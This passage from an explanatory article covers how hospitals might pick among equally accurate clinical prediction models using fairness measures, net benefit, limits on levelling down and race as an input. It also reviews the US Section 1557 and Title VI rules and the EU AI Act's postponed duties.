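| India | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| China | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| United States | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| United Kingdom | 34.5 | 65.8 |
| France | 22.2 | 54.0 |
| Chile | 21.1 | 51.3 |

The committee had a higher average rating than the lottery in every country, although the difference was not statistically significant in China, India or Uganda after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In most countries, the most common rating for the lottery was zero. Similarly, American participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues rarely chose a random outcome when two models disagreed.

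A hospital should be careful about applying these ratings to a care programme. The participants judged plans for giving vaccines to nurses, and neither plan involved an algorithm. The lottery covered all 1,000 nurses, while a partial lottery gives most places to the patients with the highest scores. Thomas and colleagues also point out that their description may have led participants to think the committee could tell exactly who would benefit most. Participants might have supported the committee less if they had known how uncertain such judgements are.

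People who lose a lottery may also react differently from people who only read about one. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who initially missed out on a vaccine were 22% more likely to refuse it later if a lottery had decided who got it first than if they didn't know the method. Refusals were even more common under some rules that gave priority by risk, such as favouring areas with more infections. A hospital that turns patients away one year and invites them the next would therefore need to explain its method well, whether it uses a ranking or a lottery.

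## Which fairness measure to use, whether to use race, and who decides

A Rashomon set gives a hospital a range of models that perform almost equally well, but does not rank them. To choose one, somebody has to pick a fairness measure and decide whether the model may use race. Different measures can favour different models, and there is hardly any evidence that clinicians choose well between them. American law currently requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such models, but does not prescribe a fairness measure.

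### Three measures, three choices

The three invented models below predict hospital admission for two groups of 1,000 patients each. The hospital admits 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B. Each model correctly flags 480 of these 600 patients and raises 320 false alarms, so all three have an accuracy of 78%. The models give two levels of risk, high for flagged patients and low for the rest. For a model to be calibrated for both groups, each level must correspond to the same admission rate in A and B.

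| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, A and B | 80% and 80% | 75% and 90% | 90% and 60% |
| Patients flagged, A and B | 52% and 28% | 40% and 40% | 60% and 20% |
| Admission rate if flagged, A and B | 62% and 57% | 75% and 45% | 60% and 60% |
| Admission rate if not flagged, A and B | 17% and 6% | 17% and 3% | 10% and 10% |
| Measure that favours it | Equal opportunity | Statistical parity | Calibration |

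A stricter tolerance can't settle this, because the models tie exactly.

Even with a combined score, someone has to choose which fairness measures to include, and that choice largely determines which model ranks first. FAIM's fairness ranking index, with its three usual measures, puts Model 1 slightly ahead of Model 2 (29.8 against 28.6) and Model 3 far behind (11.1). If the hospital adds statistical parity as a fourth measure, Model 2 ranks first by a wide margin, whatever the order of the measures.

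### What the clinical literature recommends

Medical researchers have not agreed on a fairness measure. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 different fairness measures in 42 relevant publications. Researchers had developed only 19 of these measures specifically for health care. Thirty-three of the 63 depend on a threshold, and only one assesses clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

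Matos and colleagues suggest first asking whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable standard for judging a model. If the records reflect unequal access to care, a model that matches them equally well in every group will preserve that inequality. In that case, a measure that does not use recorded outcomes, such as statistical parity, makes more sense. If the records are acceptable, the hospital should compare the model's performance across groups, using a measure suited to whether staff see predicted risks or only flags.

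Their advice counts against two of the three measures in FAIM's index. They advise against equalised odds because it merges two kinds of error, which makes it hard to interpret. They also advise against comparing balanced accuracy, and the gap in balanced accuracy is half the gap in Liu and colleagues' balanced error rate, which is also in the index. They are more favourable to the third measure, equal opportunity, as long as the hospital also reports false positives. For predicted risks, they recommend comparing AUCs between groups and drawing a calibration plot for each group.

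These verdicts are expert judgements, and Matos and colleagues call for simulations and studies on real data to test them. The recommendation to compare AUCs has a weakness for a hospital that flags patients, because two groups can have the same AUC but very different sensitivities at the hospital's threshold.

The choice of fairness measure also depends on the clinical setting. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes it as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Missing a patient in triage can be fatal, so there is a strong case for equal sensitivity across patient groups. In screening, false alarms may lead many healthy people to have unnecessary tests, so a hospital could reasonably care more about how false alarms are distributed across those groups.

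### Judging models by net benefit

Equalising error rates at a threshold can make both groups worse off. Suppose the predicted risks are well calibrated in both groups and a missed patient is four times as bad as a false alarm, which makes 20% the best risk threshold. Flagging everyone above 20% then does the most good in each group. Sensitivity may still differ between the groups, because more of the sick patients in one group may have risks well above 20%.

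To close that gap, the hospital might start flagging patients with a 15% risk in one group and stop flagging patients with a 25% risk in the other. For every 100 patients newly flagged at 15%, it gains 15 correct flags and 85 false alarms. Each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag, so the net loss equals 6.25 correct flags. For every 100 patients no longer flagged at 25%, it loses 25 correct flags and avoids 75 false alarms, which is also a net loss of 6.25.

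Net benefit puts this reasoning into one number for each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

Prevalence is the share of the group with the outcome, and w is the odds at the threshold, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For group B under Model 1, the false positive rate is 15% (120 of 800), so

net benefit = 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.13.

For group B, the model is therefore as useful as one that correctly flags 130 of every 1,000 patients and raises no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does flagging everyone in this group.

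Under Models 1, 2 and 3, net benefit is 0.270, 0.275 and 0.300 for group A, and 0.130, 0.125 and 0.100 for group B. The average over both groups is 0.200 for each model, because all three produce the same total numbers of correct flags and false alarms. The hospital therefore can't choose between them on average net benefit, but the group values show how the choice affects each group. Moving from Model 1 to Model 3 lowers group B's net benefit by the equivalent of 30 correct flags per 1,000 patients and raises group A's by the same amount.

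Equal net benefit isn't a sensible target, because a group with fewer cases has less to gain. Matos and colleagues favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group, guided by clinical relevance. With a minimum sensitivity of 70%, for example, Model 3 would fail because it reaches only 60% in group B. A hospital could first apply such minimums to a Rashomon set, then compare disparities among the models that pass.

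There are good objections to relying on net benefit alone. It is calculated from recorded outcomes, so if the outcome is cost rather than illness, a high net benefit only means that the model is good at identifying expensive patients. It also requires a threshold based on harms and benefits, but in a programme with limited places, the number of places sets the cut-off. Finally, a gap in net benefit between groups can matter even when every group gains. Matos and colleagues point out that the groups who benefit least at first may also be the first to suffer when the model's performance declines.

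The only clinical utility measure in their review, subgroup net benefit, came from a preprint and needs more testing. I doubt many hospitals have tried it.

### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the model gets worse for the group it served better. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down. Suppose the baseline model has a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. Model 1 has a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, and model 2 has 80% in group A and 78% in group B. If false alarms are the same, model 2 is at least as good as the baseline for both groups and much better than model 1. But a search that minimises disparity picks model 1, because its gap is zero.

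This risk is real in clinical data. The fairness penalties that Pfohl and colleagues tested on hospital records mostly reduced performance within every group. The Boston comparison of FAIM with other methods also hints at it. There, the Reductions method nearly closed the sensitivity gap, but overall sensitivity fell by about six points. Overall sensitivity is an average over the subgroups, so at least one of them must have lost sensitivity. Specificity also rose, so part of the loss probably came from flagging fewer patients. With FAIM, overall sensitivity rose by a point, so at least one subgroup gained.

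The tolerance offers little protection, particularly to small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients, its accuracy can fall by 20 points while overall accuracy falls by only one. A hospital can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group:

L_g(f) ≤ L_g(f∗) + ε_g for every group g,

where L_g is the loss among patients in that group. Auerbach and colleagues' test has a similar safeguard, since an alternative has to improve accuracy for both groups as well as narrow the gap.

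To detect levelling down, the hospital should compare each group's results under the baseline and the fairer model, using the same test patients. It should compare net benefit as well as sensitivity, because a model can raise sensitivity just by flagging more people, and net benefit accounts for the extra false alarms. The AUC within each group helps to explain a loss. If it has stayed the same, a different threshold may restore the lost sensitivity. If it has fallen, the model ranks that group's patients less well, and no threshold will fully repair that.

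Sometimes one group can gain only if another loses. If a care programme has 250 places, for example, giving more of them to Black patients means giving fewer to White patients. Whether that is justified depends on priorities, but a loss that helps nobody is much harder to defend.

### Race as an input

Leaving race out helped in the Boston admission models, but it can do harm elsewhere. If race carries information that the other inputs lack, a model without it may underestimate some patients' risk, and those patients may miss a test or treatment that would have helped them. Matos and colleagues accept that some sensitive attributes may reflect biological differences that legitimately affect health.

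One argument against using race is that the categories are crude. A patient of mixed ancestry may not fit any of them, and two hospitals may record the same person differently. Race often stands in for poverty, housing or earlier care, which a hospital could try to measure directly. Correcting for race can also mean treating the results of past inequality as normal.

Doctors have estimated kidney function both with and without race. They estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can generally start collecting waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplier had an estimate of 20.9 after it, and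 so had to wait longer to qualify.

Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, refitted the equation without race and compared estimates with direct measurements. The figures are median errors in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface area.

| Equation based on creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
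|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black patients, the typical error hardly changed in size, but it went from too high to too low. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier diagnosis and referral, but it can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold a drug the patient could safely take. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Someone who judges fairness by calibration could therefore prefer the old equation, while someone mainly worried about late referral of Black patients would prefer the new one.

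The best solution was to measure a second substance in the blood, cystatin C. Equations that added it were more accurate without race and had smaller differences between the groups. The same approach would probably help with Rashomon sets. If all the good models without race are badly calibrated for one group, the hospital should look for a missing input before debating whether to use race.

If the set contains models that don't use race and are well calibrated in every group, there is little reason to keep race as an input. A hospital can easily check whether it does, but the check still requires recording patients' race, because measuring a disparity between groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

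### Who should choose

Developers make many of these choices by default because they write the code that ranks the models. They understand the trade-offs between measures but may not know the consequences of a missed case on a particular ward, which clinicians know better. Patients are affected by the errors and may care about things that neither group has thought of, such as having to explain their symptoms again after a false alarm. Regulators can set minimum standards but can't pick a threshold for every hospital.

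A hospital committee that includes clinicians and patients could sensibly choose the outcome, the fairness measure and the minimum performance before anyone sees the candidate models. Developers would then search the set, and clinicians would review the leading candidates for predictors they distrust. Choosing the fairness measure first matters most, because people who have already seen the results can pick a measure that favours the model they like.

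*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a postpartum depression model whose developers followed part of this order. They chose equal error rates between White and non-White patients as the primary measure, then tested ways to improve rates of positive predictions. The review mainly covers heart disease and COVID-19. A broader database search in January 2025 found only five papers on new clinical risk models that made fairness measures a core part of the assessment, so hospitals have few examples to follow.

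Little is known about whether clinicians would choose well from a Rashomon set, and the FAIM results don't answer the question. There is some reason for caution, because doctors in the care-management programme studied by Obermeyer and colleagues corrected only a small part of the algorithm's racial bias when they decided whom to enrol. But those doctors were choosing individual patients, which is a different task from comparing models.

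Researchers could test this directly by showing several panels of clinicians the same ten models and comparing the panels' choices with the model selected using the index, on new patients. If the panels disagreed widely, or picked models that did worse for some groups, the clinician's review would need a narrower role.

### How the choice can hide discrimination

Anyone who can choose a fairer model from the set can also choose a less fair one. An administrator who wanted fewer patients from group B to get early beds could choose Model 3, which flags only 20% of them, and truthfully say that it is calibrated and as accurate as the others. Using a technical reason to hide a discriminatory motive in this way is known as masking. The exact searches described earlier make masking easier because they can also find the least fair of the good models.

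An outsider who sees only the chosen model can't detect this. The hospital should therefore keep a record of:

- the outcome, fairness measure and groups, with the date when it fixed them and the reasons;
- the tolerance, its unit and the types of model it searched;
- the range of disparities among the good models, and where the baseline and the chosen model lie in it;
- each group's sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration under both models;
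- who made the choice, and why they rejected any fairer candidate.

The range is the most informative entry in the record. If the sensitivity gap among good models runs from 0 to 30 points and the hospital chose a model with a 30-point gap, it owes people a convincing explanation. Someone determined to cheat could still run the search privately and report only part of it, but an outside auditor with access to the data could rerun the search and find the missing models.

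### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the rule, defines these as any automated or non-automated tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* notes that this definition covers simple flowcharts as well as neural networks.

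The rule imposes three duties, which Kulik and Eckerle (2024) reproduce in full. A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The second and third duties have applied since May 1, 2025.

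Manatt adds that the rule doesn't specify how to identify or reduce the risks. Choosing a fairer model from a Rashomon set and documenting the choice could well count as a reasonable effort, but these duties don't require a hospital to search for a fairer model or to use a particular fairness measure.

The focus on inputs has odd results. FAIM's chosen model for Boston leaves out race and sex but uses age, so a hospital that adopted it would have to identify it and reduce any risk of discrimination. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost had severe racial bias but did not use race, so the duty to identify tools that use race would not have applied to it. The general ban on discrimination covers all tools, whatever their inputs.

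In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule, including these duties, remains in force.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in health care

American disparate-impact law covers practices that look neutral but have unequal effects. Under it, lenders may be liable for passing over a less discriminatory alternative. The question is whether hospitals face the same liability.

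For race, the most direct legal route was Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, regulations under Title VI also prohibited unintentional discriminatory effects. After the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, individuals could not sue over such effects, so enforcement depended on the government.

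The government has largely closed this route. The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the same change on July 23, 2026. Its rule took effect the next day, according to Brossi and Crossan (2026) in *Holland & Knight Health Dose*.

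HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to balance outcomes by race. The head of its civil rights office said the department would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, Rosenbaum (2026) had already criticized the Justice Department's version of this reasoning. She argues that the statute simply prohibits "discrimination", and that regulators understood from the start that this included unintentional effects.

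Section 1557 may still cover disparate impact, which Rosenbaum calls a core feature of the law's design. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the new HHS rule changes only Title VI. But Section 1557 defines its ban on race discrimination by reference to Title VI, so a court could decide that the narrower reading of Title VI now applies to Section 1557 too. This argument is weaker against claims about sex, age or disability, which rest on other statutes. The rule also leaves stronger state laws in place. A hospital in late 2026 therefore can't assume that federal law requires it to adopt the fairest good model, or that federal law never will.

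The change also affects which methods are safest. According to LeadingAge, one of the deleted provisions let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. Without it, separate thresholds by race look riskier. A model that does not use race to make predictions is easier to defend, even if the hospital compared results by race when choosing it. However, the official criticism of racial balancing leaves some doubt about that as well. Section 1557's own rule still permits voluntary, nondiscriminatory steps to overcome limited participation by a group.

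HHS will continue to use statistical disparities, together with other evidence, to judge whether discrimination was intentional. If a hospital's records show that it found a fairer, equally accurate model and rejected it without a reason, investigators could treat that as a sign of intent. This gives hospitals an incentive not to look for fairer models, since a search could create such a record. But a hospital that never searches can't show that it made a reasonable effort to reduce the risk of discrimination.

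No single statistic settles the legal question. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Model 1, the one with equal sensitivity, would fail it badly, with a ratio of 28 to 52, or 54%. Matos and colleagues say the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture disparate-impact law. They consider conditional statistical parity closer to European Union non-discrimination law. This measure requires equal rates of positive predictions among patients who are alike on legitimate factors, such as other illnesses.

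### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including checks for bias in developers' data. These duties do not yet apply to hospitals. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so it could cover a model that helps decide who gets care first, but might not cover one that only helps staff plan beds. In the meantime, European hospitals have to follow existing non-discrimination law, and those choosing a model now may want to keep the records they would need later.
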